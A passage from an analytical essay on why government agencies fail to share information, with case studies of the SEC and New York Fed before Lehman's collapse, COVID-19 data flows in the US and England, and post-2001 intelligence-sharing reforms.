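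European Union agencies depend heavily on national authorities for information. In *Friend or Foe?* (2016), Madalina Busuioc asked why those authorities cooperate willingly in some fields and hardly at all in others. She found that reputation explained the difference. National authorities cooperated when it helped their standing and held back when it threatened to make them less distinctive, because the EU agency might become known for work that had been theirs.

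Busuioc's explanation is closer to protecting turf than to mistrust as described here. An official who says he does not trust another agency may mean that it would misuse his information, or that it would use the information well and take the credit. Busuioc compared a small number of cases, so her study cannot show which meaning is more common. It suggests that complaints about trust are weak evidence of mistrust unless the official can say what harm he feared.

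### What each agency knew about Lehman Brothers

After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) both put teams inside Lehman Brothers and received its daily reports on liquidity, its cash and the securities it could quickly turn into cash. Lehman borrowed much of its money overnight, so it could fail within days if lenders lost confidence. In June it announced a record liquidity pool of $45 billion.

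The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to examine the failure, and his team interviewed more than 250 people. In *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) told a House committee that part of this pool was not liquid. On 12 June Lehman had placed $2 billion with Citibank, which settled many of Lehman's trades and wanted a "comfort deposit" before it would continue. Lehman could legally withdraw the money, but doing so would have disrupted the business it ran through Citibank. Later that month Lehman began pledging about $5 billion in securities to JPMorgan, its main clearing bank. It kept counting nearly all of this as liquid.

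The SEC learned about the Citibank deposit in June and thought Lehman should not count it. According to Valukas, the SEC did not tell the New York Fed, which found out only in late August.

An e-mail from the time complicates this account. It appears in the *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010), compiled by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. On 19 June a New York Fed monitor reported to more than 30 colleagues that Lehman had agreed to place $2 billion with Citibank "not as collateral but in case of difficulties". The recipients included the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, and two officials, Jan Voigts and Arthur Angulo, who would return to the matter in August. So the New York Fed knew about the deposit within a week, but it apparently did not know that Lehman was counting the money as liquid.

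| Fact | When the SEC knew | When the New York Fed knew |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman placed $2 billion with Citibank | June | 19 June |
| Lehman counted it as liquid | June | About 20 August |
| JPMorgan wanted $5 billion in collateral | Late August | July at the latest |
| Lehman counted that as liquid too | 12 September | About 20 August |

On 20 August Voigts and Angulo worked out that Lehman had about $7 billion less available than it reported. Voigts's e-mail that day covered both the Citibank and the JPMorgan money, so by then the New York Fed had the whole figure and only the SEC lacked part of it. Valukas, however, described the figure as the "combined knowledge of the government" and said that neither agency had it because they had not talked.

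The SEC nearly found the missing information itself. When it heard in late August that JPMorgan wanted $5 billion, it asked Lehman about it, and Lehman's treasurer replied that this would not affect the liquidity pool. The New York Fed already had information that contradicted him. The SEC also had reason to be suspicious because it knew how Lehman had treated the Citibank deposit, but as Valukas observed, it never asked whether there were other deposits like that one.

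On 10 September Lehman said it had about $41 billion in liquidity. Two days later an SEC analyst, Michael Hsu, wrote to a colleague at the New York Fed that this liquidity was "almost totally locked up with clearing banks". By then Lehman had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash, and it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

### Who was responsible for Lehman?

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke and Geithner all regarded the SEC as Lehman's regulator. Geithner called the New York Fed a "rather late, reluctant creditor" that could get information from Lehman only because it stood ready to lend to the firm. The New York Fed's staff agreed. Voigts said that how Lehman reported its liquidity was "up to the SEC and the world".

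The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, replied that his agency's legal authority covered only Lehman's brokerage subsidiary, not the parent company. Lehman had accepted SEC supervision of the whole group in 2005 because the European Union would otherwise have insisted on supervising it. The arrangement was voluntary, but Lehman could hardly leave it. Valukas concluded that the SEC was clearly the main regulator. He pointed out that Cox had told the Senate in February 2008 that the SEC could act quickly on weaknesses in the parent company.

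On 7 July 2008 the Federal Reserve (2008) announced that Bernanke and Cox had signed an agreement to deepen information sharing. The SEC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2008) begins with the agencies' different missions. The SEC protects investors and keeps markets fair and orderly, while the Federal Reserve's board looks after the soundness of banks and the stability of the financial system. Each agency promised to give the other its information and analysis on the big investment banks' liquidity on an ongoing basis, but only "to the extent requested". They also agreed to collaborate in obtaining and evaluating such information, which suggests a more active role than answering requests.

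The agencies did exchange some information. Lehman gave presentations to both at once, and Hsu and his New York Fed colleague were already corresponding in July. But the New York Fed did not tell the SEC about the JPMorgan collateral, or about agreements of 26 August and 9 September that gave the clearing banks stronger rights over Lehman's assets. The SEC refused to hand over two reviews the New York Fed had asked for, which compared the investment banks' liquidity and their holdings of commercial property. It later explained that both were still drafts. Angulo dismissed the memorandum as "not significant".

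### Mistrust or confusion?

Confusion about responsibility is a much better explanation for the New York Fed's failure to act than for its failure to share information. If its officials believed that the SEC was in charge of Lehman, they had even more reason to tell the SEC that $7 billion was missing from the pool.

They gave a different reason for keeping quiet. They saw no duty to volunteer information to an agency that did not always share its own, and one of them said there was "not a warm audience" for sharing. That is resentment, or at best a demand for reciprocity, rather than concern about harm the SEC might have done with the information.

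New York Fed officials also doubted that the SEC's staff had the expertise to evaluate Lehman's data. Bernanke believed that the agency had more than it could handle and that its staff thought like enforcement lawyers rather than bankers. Cox replied that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve kept hiring his people away. The officials said all this after Lehman failed, when it suited the Federal Reserve to blame the SEC, though Bernanke dated his doubts to the Bear Stearns crisis. Doubting the recipient's competence is a kind of mistrust, but it makes sharing seem pointless more than dangerous.

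The best evidence of mistrust in the stricter sense comes from the negotiations over the memorandum. Bernanke said that he and Cox had become personally involved because some issues were "tricky", such as whether the SEC could open an investigation based on what the New York Fed told it. That question reflects the fear that a recipient will use information for a different mission, and the two agencies' missions did conflict. An SEC official who learned that Lehman was overstating its liquidity might have felt bound to make the firm correct the figure, while a New York Fed official might reasonably have expected the correction to start a run.

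Officials were certainly worried about starting a panic. According to the FCIC chronology, a Treasury adviser warned in August that even forming an industry group to plan for a default could signal concern and make things worse. When New York Fed staff met with Lehman that month to ask about its derivatives, the meeting "caused a stir", and they had to assure the firm that they were not singling it out. Yet Federal Reserve and Treasury officials discussed these dangers freely with each other by e-mail, so they did not think the information was too dangerous to share with another agency.

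The New York Fed therefore had a plausible motive to withhold information from the SEC, but no witness connected that motive to the silence about the $7 billion. The SEC's refusal to share its reviews is just as hard to interpret. An agency might hold back drafts because it fears that others will misuse them, it wants to keep its analysis to itself, or the drafts aren't very good.

On this evidence, the agencies failed to act mostly because they were confused about who was responsible, and poor relations between their staffs largely explain why they didn't share information. The memorandum made this easier to defend, because an agency that waited to be asked was arguably complying with it. Valukas thought that there was a real failure to share but that it happened "at a staff level", since the two chairmen had personally negotiated an agreement to share information. Fear of what the other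 agency would do with the information may have played a part, but nobody has shown that it did.

### What the SEC did with what it knew

The SEC did very little with this information. It left the Citibank deposit out of its own estimate of Lehman's liquidity, and its staff raised the problem with a division director, but it let Lehman keep including the money in its public figures. Matthew Eichner, a senior official in the supervision programme, explained that the SEC applied a stricter standard than anyone else and was comfortable leaving the published numbers to firms and their accountants. If a New York Fed official feared a hasty correction, that fear was therefore probably unfounded.

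The SEC could have done more, since around the beginning of 2008 it had asked Lehman to remove other assets from the pool and Lehman had complied. There was also another warning besides the deposit. According to the FCIC chronology, a New York Fed stress test in June found that Lehman might have to pay out $66 billion in a crisis and had only $51 billion available. Neither the SEC nor the New York Fed ordered Lehman to change anything.

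More sharing might still have helped. The missing $7 billion was about a sixth of the reported pool and harder to overlook than $2 billion, and the SEC would have known that Lehman's treasurer had given it a false assurance. Valukas thought that if someone had made Lehman disclose the Citibank deposit in June, when the sum was still fairly small, the firm presumably could not have kept counting larger and larger amounts. He thought earlier action would have left more chances for a soft landing, though he did not claim it would have saved the firm.

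At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010), Representative Spencer Bachus argued that the regulators had needed no new law to share information. His colleague Ed Perlmutter wanted a council where they would be "forced to talk". A council could have given the SEC the $7 billion figure in August, but it is doubtful that the SEC would have used it, given the New York Fed's example. The New York Fed had the full figure on 20 August and adjusted its own estimate, but did not ask Lehman to correct its public estimate.

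## Were agencies unwilling or unable to share? The evidence from COVID-19

Turf, fear, confidentiality and mistrust can all make an agency unwilling to share. Sceptics reply that the agency was often unable to. It may lack the legal power to send the information, its records may be in a format the recipient can't read, or the one employee who could extract them may be busy with something more urgent. The recipient sees only that nothing has arrived, so it can't tell these problems from hoarding.

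### The sceptics' case

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote several books on intelligence reform, was an early doubter. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), quoted by Sales, he wrote that the 9/11 Commission's report identified "no current impediments to the flow of information" about Islamist terrorism among the intelligence agencies. Perhaps, he suggested, "sharing is not a problem after all". He had a point about timing, since the Commission published its report nearly three years after the attacks and most of its examples of withholding predated them. A reader could accept its whole account of Hazmi and Mihdhar and still wonder whether anything remained to be fixed.

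Posner's position was more complicated than the quotation suggests. Sales also lists the book among works that favour more sharing, and Posner's complaint that sharing was "going nowhere" comes from another book, published a year later. The two remarks are compatible if reformers were working on the wrong problem.

The NSA described practical obstacles to sharing in its internal newsletter. In November 2005 a reader asked what the agency thought of the Commission's call for "need to share". The Intercept published the reply, *SID Mailbag* (2005), in 2018 from the files Edward Snowden leaked. According to the reply, the NSA still had to limit access to "raw" intercepts, those not yet evaluated or stripped of details about Americans, because the orders governing them had not changed much since 2001. The agency had also tried to open a set of counterterrorism databases to more than 30 analysts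 from the Defense Intelligence Agency, but had run into trouble with bandwidth and servers. The analysts also needed training to understand and verify the data.

The newsletter is better evidence than a press release because the NSA wrote it for its own employees. But it is still the NSA's account of its own conduct, and the obstacles were not all practical. The NSA also defended "need to know" in the newsletter as a way to protect sources. It widened access mainly by bringing other agencies' analysts under its own legal authority or by posting its people to those agencies. Both solutions kept it in control of the material, so an agency that cared about its autonomy would have chosen them too.

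Inability to share is easier to identify in the COVID-19 response because agencies had fewer reasons to withhold information. County case counts had little value to foreign spy services, and the agencies broadly agreed on their goals. Much of the sharing was also vertical, between bodies that did different jobs and had less reason to compete for credit.

### How to tell the two apart

One way to tell whether an agency was unable or unwilling to share information is to see whether it shares once the obstacle is removed. An agency that was unable should start soon afterwards, while an unwilling one will probably raise another objection.

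A computer error in England is a clear example of an agency being willing to share information but unable to. In the autumn of 2020, Public Health England (PHE), the national public health agency, used an automated process to pass positive test results to contact tracers. Over eight days the process left out 15,841 cases because the files had exceeded the size limit of their spreadsheet format. Staff noticed the error on the evening of 2 October and had sent all the cases to the tracers by about 1 a.m. the next day. The delay did harm because infected people's contacts went on mixing with others.

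Few cases are that clear. An agency that is willing to share can fail the test because removing one obstacle left another in place. Obstacles also tend to disappear during scandals, when refusing is too embarrassing, so an unwilling agency may share anyway and pass the test.

A hypothetical example shows how much a scandal weakens the test. Suppose that an agency withholding information is equally likely to be unable or unwilling to share it. In quiet times, 80 percent of unable agencies share within a month after the obstacle is removed, and so do 20 percent of unwilling ones. If the agency shares, the chance that it was merely unable rises from 50 to 80 percent. Now suppose that newspapers are attacking the agency that month, so that 90 percent of unable agencies and 70 percent of unwilling ones share. Sharing then raises the chance that the agency was merely unable to only 56 percent.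 But if the agency still doesn't share despite the attacks, the chance that it is unwilling is 75 percent.

### What the states could send the CDC

The CDC compiles America's national disease figures but has no general legal power to make anyone supply them. According to the CDC's *Public Health Data Authority*, the agency relies almost entirely on voluntary reporting, and the data it receives don't include names. The power to require reports belongs largely to state and local governments. Sekar and Napili (2020) explained to Congress in *Tracking COVID-19* that state and local rules often determine which data health departments collect and how.

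The states therefore sent the CDC figures that were not comparable. G2 Intelligence's *Federal COVID-19 Testing Data Collection Effort Has Been Ineffective* reports several of the problems that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020. Some states counted the people they had tested and others counted samples. Suppose 1,000 people take 1,500 tests, and 100 of them test positive once each. A state that counted people would report that 10 percent were positive, while a state that counted samples would report 6.7 percent. Some states also included antibody tests, which detect past infections, and the CDC presented the totals as tests for the virus.

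These problems did harm even though none of them involved hoarding data. GAO reported in January 2021 that incomplete and inconsistent state testing data had made it harder to get resources to the people and places that needed them most, according to Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021).

A new federal rule provides partial evidence on whether agencies were unwilling or unable to share. From 1 August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, required laboratories to report their COVID-19 test results. Six months later GAO still described the figures as incomplete and inconsistent, but the rule applied to laboratories and could not by itself make every state count in the same way. Nor could it supply information that nobody had recorded. In September 2020 GAO found gaps in the CDC's data on patients'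 race and ethnicity. State health departments used different case-report forms, which did not all include the same questions.

Staff shortages added to the delay, because state and local health departments often have to track down missing details themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a county gets 500 case reports a day, 200 of them lack important details, and each of those takes 15 minutes to complete. That is 50 hours of work a day. Four people working eight-hour days can complete 128 reports, so the backlog grows by 72 a day and passes 2,000 within a month, and to the CDC the county would appear to have stopped sending complete reports.

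The CDC had some ability to address the gaps in its data. GAO noted that the CDC's July 2020 strategy for improving data on race and ethnicity did not consider whether the agency needed the authority to require those data, and recommended that it determine this.

Without such a power, the CDC has to negotiate data use agreements, which set out what a recipient may do with the data. When vaccinations began in December 2020, it needed agreements with each state, territories and several large cities, and it asked for names, birth dates and addresses. Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, objected that immigrants without legal status would avoid the vaccine if they thought the federal government would learn who they were. The CDC said it would not use the records for immigration enforcement, and it let states remove the names.

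States across the country then sent vaccination records, though for much of 2021 Texas supplied only statewide totals. So the states were mostly able and willing to share once they had an agreement they could accept. But the names were missing because Cuomo had deliberately chosen to protect the people who supplied the information, and the studies of immigrants and the police suggest that his worry was reasonable.

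### The July 2020 order on hospital data

Hospitals began reporting their numbers of COVID-19 patients and free beds to the CDC in late March 2020, when the agency added a COVID-19 module to an existing reporting system. According to a statement in the record of a 2020 U.S. House hearing, experienced CDC scientists cleaned the data and published regional reports, which state and local health authorities, hospitals and disease modellers used to judge how severe the outbreak was nearby. However, the system was reportedly overstretched and short of resources, according to the same statement.

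In July, HHS gave hospitals less than a week to stop reporting to the CDC and start sending their figures to a new departmental database. Officials said the CDC's system was too slow and incomplete to guide the distribution of scarce drugs such as remdesivir. Critics suspected that the Trump administration wanted to control embarrassing numbers.

The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, said that his staff would keep their access, so in principle the agency could still see the data after the move. Outsiders did lose access to some data. The CDC took down its public pages on hospital capacity, then put them back about a day later on the department's instructions. Missouri's hospital association temporarily lost the figures it used to track the state's beds.

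If the slow system was the problem, replacing it should have produced better data, and eventually it did. In December 2020 HHS began publishing figures for individual hospitals, in more detail than the CDC had. This makes it less likely that the department moved the data to hide it. But in August the government had also made reporting a condition of taking part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and few hospitals can survive without Medicare's money. That threat may have improved the data more than the new database did. The move was also heavily publicised from the first day, which might have led HHS to abandon any plan to control the figures.

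### Leicester's test results

In the first months of the pandemic, the main problem in England was that the government had little information to share. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government 'effectively blind' during pandemic, inquiry finds*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) that the government gave up community testing in March 2020 because it lacked tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. The inquiry also criticised ministers for failing to work with local authorities, which already had expertise in contact tracing. Involving local officials earlier might have given the government more information.

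By early summer the government did have the information. It divided tests into "pillars". Pillar 1 covered hospitals and PHE's own laboratories. Pillar 2 covered home tests and drive-through centres, whose samples went to centrally controlled laboratories. By June, Pillar 2 made up most of the testing.

Councils could see the hospital figures for their area. But the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Central control* (2020) reported that the government published pillar 2 (community) test results only for England's nine regions, so anyone could look up the East Midlands but not Leicester, a city within it. Greater Manchester had six times as many cases as its officials had known about.

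Regional health teams had been asking for the detailed results since the beginning of May, according to the trade publication Pharmafile. Yvette Cooper, the MP for a constituency in the Wakefield area, said that health officials there had fought for months to get them. Leicester's mayor, Peter Soulsby, told the Press Association that he had tried "for weeks" and got access only on Thursday 25 June (*Local leaders criticise slow response to share case and test data*, 2020). Four days later the government announced that Leicester would go back into lockdown. Restrictions were easing across the rest of the country at the time, according to the Local Government Association's *How Leicester rose to the challenge of the first local lockdown* (2020).

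Anyone who saw only pillar 1 data would have missed most of Leicester's new cases in late June. Pillar 1 contained 80 new cases in the city between 13 and 26 June. John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, found that pillar 2 by then accounted for more than 90 percent of the city's new cases. The London Economic reported that official figures showed 1,056 cases in Leicester since the start of the pandemic, while the data newly available to the council showed 3,216.

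The law probably did not prevent the government from sending these results sooner. In March 2020 the health secretary issued notices telling health bodies and councils to share confidential patient information when they needed it to deal with the virus, but Leicester got its data more than three months later.

There was a technical problem, though, because the two pillars used separate systems and one person could appear in both. When the government began publishing combined figures for each local authority on 2 July, it removed about 30,000 duplicate cases from the national total. Officials might well have hesitated to release numbers they knew were too high.

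That explains caution about publication better than it explains the wait. A health director deciding where to send a mobile testing unit could have used a list with some duplicates. The regional totals also show that somebody could already sort the results by place, at least roughly. And the postcode data reached councils before the combined figures were ready, so merging the pillars can't have been essential.

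The only explanation on record from inside PHE came from an anonymous official, who told reporters that ministers had decided against publication. This is weak evidence that the government chose to withhold data from councils, because ministers might have decided that separately. On balance, the government seems to have been unwilling to share data in May and June, or at least too uninterested to make an effort. It may have wanted to keep the response under central control, or doubted that councils would keep the figures confidential. Leicestershire County Council's *COVID-19* gives some support to the second possibility. It says that PHE started supplying data at the end of June but that the council was "not allowed to publish postcode level data". Privacy might also explain this restriction, since a small area can have so few cases that neighbours could guess who was ill.

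Some information was still missing after the breakthrough. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism described cumbersome bureaucracy around the new postcode data. In the first week of the lockdown, Leicester's director of education told Schools Week that he still had no age breakdown of the infected children, which he needed because outbreaks had partly or completely closed ten schools. Public Health England's own specialists could by then examine the city in some detail. Its report *COVID-19 exceedances in Leicester, June 2020* (2020), dated 1 July, analyses the cases by ethnicity and place of residence and includes modelling.

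That month, Gill, Sridhar and Godlee (2020) complained in *Lessons from Leicester* that the testing system did not seem to be serving its main purpose of triggering prompt local action. With earlier data, the council could have tried targeted measures about seven weeks sooner, but nobody knows how well they would have worked in May, so it is unclear whether they would have spared Leicester its lockdown.

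A year later the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that the national test and trace service had generally improved the data it gave councils, but that councils still struggled to get it in time to deal with local outbreaks. By 2021 events in Leicester had made the harm from delay obvious, and ministers had no clear reason to withhold data from councils, so the later delays look more like inability than unwillingness. But giving councils' needs low priority would also have caused such delays.

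The problem has persisted since the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include new mechanisms for the timely collection, analysis and secure sharing of data. The association of local public health directors, responding to the November 2026 report, was still asking for postcode-level data that the health service and councils would share "as a matter of course" (ADPH, 2026). The association represents the recipients of data, who have an interest in asking for more, but its request does not seem excessive after what happened in Leicester.

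### What the CDC did not publish

In February 2022 the CDC, which had spent two years waiting for data from others, came under attack for withholding its own. Mandavilli's *New York Times* article *CDC Isn't Publishing Large Portions of the COVID-19 Data It Collects* reported that for more than a year the agency had broken down hospital admissions by age, race and vaccination status but had published little of the result. When it released its first substantial figures on how well boosters worked in adults under 65, it left out those aged 18 to 49, the group its data showed was least likely to benefit.

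The CDC withheld these breakdowns from the public as well as from other agencies. City and state health departments could have used them to decide whom to reach first, but departments without their own source in the CDC did not have them.

The agency's stated reasons, as summarised by the Columbia Journalism Review, were that some numbers were "not yet ready for prime time", the bureaucracy was slow, and the public might misread certain trends, especially figures on vaccinated people in hospital. The last worry has some basis. Once nearly everyone has had a vaccine, many hospital patients will be vaccinated even if it works well. If 900 of 1,000 people are vaccinated, and 1 percent of the vaccinated and 5 percent of the unvaccinated end up in hospital, there will be nine vaccinated patients and five unvaccinated ones. A careless reader could conclude that the vaccine is harmful when it has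 cut the risk of hospitalisation by four-fifths.

But the CDC could have published the rates alongside the totals. Jessica Malaty Rivera, who had worked on a volunteer project that tracked COVID-19 data, argued that people misread missing data even more readily than published data. The CDC's fear was a form of mistrust in the recipient, and it would justify withholding the figures only if doing so misled people less than publishing them.

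The agency also blamed outdated systems. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee (2022), then in the minority, objected in a letter to the CDC's director that the agency had received more than $1 billion to modernise them. That excuse becomes weaker with each year after the funding, although a working database takes time to build.

The test gives different results for different parts of the data. Some states and cities had sent the CDC measurements of the virus in wastewater since the start of the pandemic, but Becker's Hospital Review reports that the agency needed time to build a system that could present them clearly. It added them to its website on 4 February 2022, before the *Times* article appeared. The booster figures for younger adults suggest unwillingness more than inability. The CDC left them out until the *Times* asked, so it evidently had them in a form it could release.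 The hospital breakdowns are harder to classify, because the agency gave both technical and non-technical reasons, and nobody removed them one at a time to see which had held the data back.

### Sorting the episodes

| Episode | What changed | Did the information flow? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| English test results lost in a spreadsheet, 2020 | Staff found the fault | Within hours | Unable |
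| State testing data for the CDC, 2020 | Laboratories had to report | Only in part, because states still counted differently | Mostly unable |
| State vaccination records, 2020–21 | States and the CDC signed agreements | Yes, often without names | Unable at first, then willing with limits |
| Hospital reporting, July 2020 | HHS replaced the CDC's system | Yes, but reporting also became a condition of Medicare | Undecided |
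| Leicester's test results, 2020 | Notices in March told agencies to share | Not until late June | Mostly unwilling |
| Data for English councils, 2021 | Test and trace improved its provision | Yes, but often late | Undecided |
| CDC wastewater data, 2022 | The CDC built a system | Yes | Unable |
| CDC booster figures, 2022 | A newspaper asked | Yes | Unwilling |
| CDC hospital breakdowns, 2022 | No single obstacle went away | Unclear | Undecided |

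This evidence largely supports the sceptics. Inability explains more of these episodes than it did of the intelligence and banking cases, and it explains most of the problems with information travelling up from counties and states to the national agency. The clearest unwillingness involved information travelling down to a city or out to the public. This pattern is plausible, because a national agency usually has more lawyers and programmers than a county, and so fewer practical reasons not to share, and it is also more likely to take the blame when people misread a national figure. But nine episodes from two countries are too few to establish a rule, and most of them came to light because somebody complained.

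Inability can also result from earlier choices. GAO's *Public Health Emergencies* points out that federal law had required HHS more than 15 years earlier to set up a national network with a standard data format, which would have given public health agencies nearly real-time information, but HHS still had not done so. A state that couldn't send compatible figures in 2020 was truly unable to share them, but the department and Congress had had more than a decade to put more money and effort into the network. An agency that builds such a system pays for it now, while much of the benefit goes to other agencies in some future emergency, so incentives may discourage sharing long before anyone asks for the data.

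Agencies have many other things to spend money on and no one can foresee every need, so a missing system does not always mean disguised unwillingness. It is fairer to ask whether the holder knew what was missing, had the means to provide it and put it off anyway. HHS had been told what was missing, in a statute and in repeated GAO reviews, so the network is a much less innocent failure than the spreadsheet.

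## Can orders, rewards or mergers make agencies share?

Governments have ordered agencies to share information, rewarded officials who do it, merged rival agencies and given others the power to demand data. Each explanation for withholding predicts that some of these remedies will work and others will fail, so the reforms that followed 2001, 2008 and COVID-19 provide a rough test of the explanations.

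| Reason for withholding | An order to share | A reward for sharing | A merger or council | A power to demand data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turf | Fails unless somebody enforces it | Works if it exceeds the advantage lost | A merger works, a council doesn't | Works, but holders look for exceptions |
| Fear | Works only if it protects the official | Works if it exceeds the risk | Changes little | Works, because obeying is the safe choice |
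| Confidentiality | Sources tell the holder less | Sources tell the holder less | Depends on who can now read the files | Works where sources must report |
| Mistrust | Brings grudging compliance | Changes little | Works if the missions merge too | Works, but the feared misuse may follow |
| Lack of means | Fails without money and staff | Changes little | Helps if the computer systems merge | Fails without working systems |

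The test is only rough because governments usually tried several remedies at once.

### The order of 2004

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required the president to create an Information Sharing Environment for terrorism information. This was a set of common rules, standards and links between systems, and each agency kept control of its own systems. According to *A Brief History of the Information Sharing Environment (ISE)*, the programme manager's office opened in April 2005.

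*Information Sharing*, a presidential commission's report, noted before the office opened that its manager could advise other agencies but had no budget or executive authority over their programmes. His term was two years, so an agency that disliked his plans could wait for him to leave. The commission wanted clear milestones and substantial penalties for missing them. A member of the council set up to coordinate the work called its first product a "plan to make a plan".

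The 2004 act also created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies. In early 2007 the director accepted every recommendation in a draft report on access to sensitive intelligence and ordered his staff to carry them all out by July. They had not fully carried out any of them by November 2008, according to *Critical Intelligence Community Management Challenges* (2008), a report by the ODNI Office of the Inspector General. Most analysts still got much of their data through personal contacts, and an analyst whom another agency refused had nobody to appeal to.

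Some agencies took the director's support for collaboration to mean that he could manage them only with the consent of the largest ones.

The inspector general of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described a culture of protecting turf, with "turf battles" even among the new organisation's own offices. The inspector general also found that the agencies' computer systems were disconnected and incompatible, which a change of attitude would not have fixed. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI also failed to agree on who did what at fusion centres, the state-run offices where police and federal analysts pool reports of threats. The director's deputy asked them in January 2006 to put their roles in writing, but nearly three years later they had not signed anything.

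In January 2009 the director of national intelligence finally ordered agencies to let analysts find out what information existed, request it and appeal against refusals. This dealt with the problem the FBI had faced over Hazmi.

### The airliner plot of December 2009

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit, but his bomb failed. His father had already gone to American officials in Nigeria, and the embassy had recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. Intelligence databases also contained other reports that partly identified him.

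Sales, writing soon afterwards, took the plot as more evidence that agencies hoard information and called it an "information-sharing epic fail". But his only specific example of an agency guarding its turf came from after the attack, when the FBI apparently decided to bring criminal charges without consulting the other agencies.

Later inquiries mostly pointed elsewhere. A preliminary review by the White House (2010) blamed human errors and systematic breakdowns. The 9/11 Commission's two former chairmen, whose testimony appears in ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010), thought that analysis had failed rather than sharing. The most detailed public account, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), lists 14 points of failure. Several concern information that did not reach someone who could have used it:

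| What went wrong | Reason given in the public summary |
|---|---|
| Key reports did not reach every relevant part of the CIA | Faulty processes, with "no intent to limit access" |
| The CIA sent out a key report only after the attack | None directly, though the committee warned against delays when staff are away on other assignments |
| An FBI analyst could not open reports that were in the FBI's own systems | Somebody had set up her computer profile wrongly |
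| The NSA did not propose him for the terrorism database | A policy against nominating people on partial identification |

None of these reasons involves turf or fear, although much of the committee's report is still classified. Most of the other failures were in searching and analysis. For example, the CIA's Counterterrorism Center searched for his name too narrowly and missed the key reports.

The plot also tested the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which Congress had created to bring all terrorism intelligence together. The reform had worked in one respect. The NCTC and the CIA both had access to all the relevant reporting, as Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr noted in a statement attached to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report. In 2000, by contrast, the news of Mihdhar's visa had stayed inside the CIA, seen only by its own staff and the FBI officers working there.

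But nobody at the NCTC had the job of following every threat. Its officials told the committee that no single agency was solely responsible for connecting the dots. Wilson's version of the turf view explains this better than the cruder version, because agencies sometimes refuse work at which they are likely to fail. The cruder version would have predicted a fight over such an important task. A simpler explanation is that Congress gave the NCTC a mission and access, but not enough staff or search tools to carry it out.

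The two senators rejected the official position that this was not a failure to share, because some of the same faults had appeared before 2001. They had a point about the CIA's late report, since the Senate Intelligence Committee thought that officers elsewhere who followed Yemen might have made the connection if the CIA had sent it out. The director's office conceded, in a statement quoted by the Daily Herald, that "institutional and technological barriers" still prevented seamless sharing. But wider access alone would probably not have stopped Abdulmutallab, because two agencies already had it.

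### Off the high-risk list

GAO put terrorism information sharing on its list of high-risk government activities in January 2005 and removed it in February 2017, after agencies had completed the nine actions GAO had asked for (GAO 2017). GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* still describes the subject as "an area with some risk".

The decision was based on real progress. For example, after a review found more than a hundred different markings for sensitive but unclassified information, the programme manager's office began replacing them with a common system. By 2017 agencies had completed 13 of the 16 objectives in their plan.

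The three remaining tasks were among the hardest. Agencies had to label their data so that searches could find it, give officials digital identities that other agencies would accept, and agree on an automated way to decide who could see what. Without these, analysts cannot safely search across agency lines, as the 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that they be able to do.

The programme manager resigned in 2017 and the president did not name a successor. GAO's *Action Needed to Further Develop the Information Sharing Environment* (2023) reports that agencies then ran some pilot projects, but no agency assessed whether the projects advanced the three objectives. The Justice Department considered this the job of the director's office, which did not do it. In 2020 Congress made matters worse by barring the president from delegating the programme to the director, who was still responsible for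 appointing its manager. State and local officials told GAO that they missed the manager, who had been able to settle disputes between the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

This history supports the turf view's prediction that sharing needs an enforcer, although the manager had achieved a lot with little formal power. It also fits the more ordinary explanation that work stops when no one is responsible for it.

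### Rewards

In December 2005 President Bush ordered agencies to make information sharing a factor in staff appraisals. The policy appeared in October 2008. Aftergood (2008), in *Intelligence Policy Would Reward Information Sharing*, welcomed the attempt to change incentives but noted that the policy had taken almost three years to announce and might take years more to put into practice.

The inspector general found "few, if any, consequences" for failing to collaborate, which is the problem this policy was meant to solve. The finding became public at a House hearing in April 2009 (Los Angeles Times, 2009), but the report was dated 12 November 2008, five weeks after the policy was announced, so it cannot show whether the policy solved the problem. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of sharing before and after.

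There are reasons to expect that counting sharing in appraisals had only a small effect. It was one factor among several, while a leak could end a career. The official's superior also wrote the appraisal and might not be grateful for help given to a rival agency.

The joint duty programme already offered a stronger reward. It borrowed from the 1986 law on military promotions and let intelligence officers advance their careers by serving in other agencies. But the agencies it was meant to change were also in charge of applying it, and the ODNI Office of the Inspector General thought that inconsistent participation and a lack of support from agency leaders put the programme at risk.

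Sales suggested judging analysts partly by how often others cite their reports, as universities judge professors. This would let the recipients decide which reports were useful. It would do little for an officer whose best information is too secret to cite, and it might encourage others to circulate many reports of little value. Rewards for sharing have hardly been tried, so their record gives little reason to doubt the turf and fear explanations, which imply that rewards should help.

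### Mergers and councils

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an older Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, took over the supervision of federal savings banks in July 2011.

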